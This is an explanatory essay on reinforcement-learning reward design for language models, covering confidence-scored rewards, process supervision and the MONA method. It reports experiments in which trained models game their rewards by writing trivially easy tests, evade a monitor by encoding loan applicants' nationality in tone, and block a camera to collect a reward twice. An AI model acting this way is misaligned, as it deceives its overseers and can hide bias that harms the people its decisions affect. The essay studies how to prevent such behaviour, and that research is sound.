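Suppose a model's best diagnosis has a 20% chance of being right. If a right answer earns 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, guessing has an expected reward of 0.2 and admitting ignorance has 0. Guessing has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is above zero. A lucky guess also earns the same 1 as a well-supported answer, so the reward doesn't encourage the model to show the user which one it has given.

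Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 with each answer, and score both. With $c$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=c-(q-c)^2 .$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. If the answer's true chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is highest when $q=p$, where it equals $p^2$. For the 20% diagnosis, a stated confidence of 0.2 earns 0.04 on average, while a stated confidence of 0.9 earns −0.45. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. A guess can still earn slightly more than nothing on average, but the model now does best by reporting low confidence in it.

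Both parts of the reward are necessary. If the model earned only the Brier part, it could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong with a confidence of 0. Some other ways of scoring confidence can still favour a deliberately wrong answer, even with the 1 for correctness. Under logarithmic scoring, an answer with an honest confidence of 50% would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

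Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the answers to many questions became uncertain. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The last two columns are averages over six other sets of questions.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other questions | Calibration error, other questions |
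|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the type of question used in training, the model trained with the confidence score was almost as accurate as the one trained only on right-or-wrong rewards, and far better calibrated. On unfamiliar questions, right-or-wrong training made calibration worse than before training, while adding the confidence score roughly halved the error. The remaining error was 0.21, which means that stated confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points, and the model sometimes expressed high confidence in two contradictory answers. A doctor who relied on its confidence in an unfamiliar type of case could still be badly misled.

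### Process supervision

The clinical and tutoring experiments both added terms to a score for the whole attempt. Process supervision instead gives feedback on individual steps. Its use in language models began with mathematics, where a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) developed the approach with human labels for each step, and later researchers generated this feedback automatically to avoid the cost of labelling.

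In 2026, Murphy and Saenz still called outcome-only training dominant for agents. Their results suggest why a designer might hesitate to adopt process supervision. Credit for intermediate steps improved performance on one task, made little difference on another, and on the third needed careful adjustment to keep the agent from asking too few questions or too many. Checking a mathematical answer or running a software test also takes much less work than checking every step that led to the result.

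Feedback on each step does not by itself stop a model from exploiting a flawed final reward. If the algorithm adds up the rewards of all steps, an early step can still get credit for a later reward that it helped corrupt. The model then learns steps that look good individually and lead to a high final score, whether or not that score is deserved.

### Approval in place of later rewards

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address this by not passing later rewards back at all. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Instead of the expected return, training under MONA considers only

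$$r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's approval, a judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer looks ahead, but the training does not. A model therefore gains nothing from setting up a later reward unless the overseer thinks the set-up is a good idea.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. It was rewarded for writing valid and correct tests, even if they didn't cover the problem. Under ordinary training it learned to write very simple tests, which made the second step easy. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better. Both versions received the same reward for each step, so the results differed because of whether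 the reward for the code also counted towards writing the tests.

Another test used invented loan applications. The model had to rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, whereas cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, which evaded the monitor. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion, then used the tone to decide. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decisions, and the model scored about as well as is possible without that information.

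The third test was a simple grid in which a program earned a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the program could block the camera first, push in two boxes and earn the reward twice. A program that took enough later steps into account learned to do this, while one trained with MONA did not. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval, the program sometimes needed to look a few steps ahead to finish the task, but within a range of look-ahead lengths it still succeeded without blocking the camera.

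These tests are small and designed to encourage cheating. The two with language models have only two steps each, and in the programming test the researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that lists the expected answer to each test. It also loses good strategies whose value the overseer doesn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, that experts thought was a blunder until it won the game. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose cheating they thought developers could still detect and correct.

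A university could apply the idea to student aid by having experienced advisers rate each term's proposed help for its likely contribution to a student's education. Training would use only those ratings and would not credit earlier terms' help when a student graduated. The policy would then learn to recommend easy courses only if advisers approved of them, and training would not have to wait five years for a reward. But if advisers underrated some kind of aid, training would not correct the mistake. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the value of taking the proposed action and then continuing as an expert would, the resulting policy does at least as well as the expert on the reward as written, but real advisers' ratings would be less exact.

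Basing the ratings on which students later graduated, because advisers can be wrong, would bring the final result back into the training. When Farquhar and colleagues replaced the approval in the loan test with the result that a fixed copy of the model obtained from each rewritten application, the model again hid nationality in its tone. If approval equals the final result, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) studies the open question of how far approval can depend on results before the protection fails.
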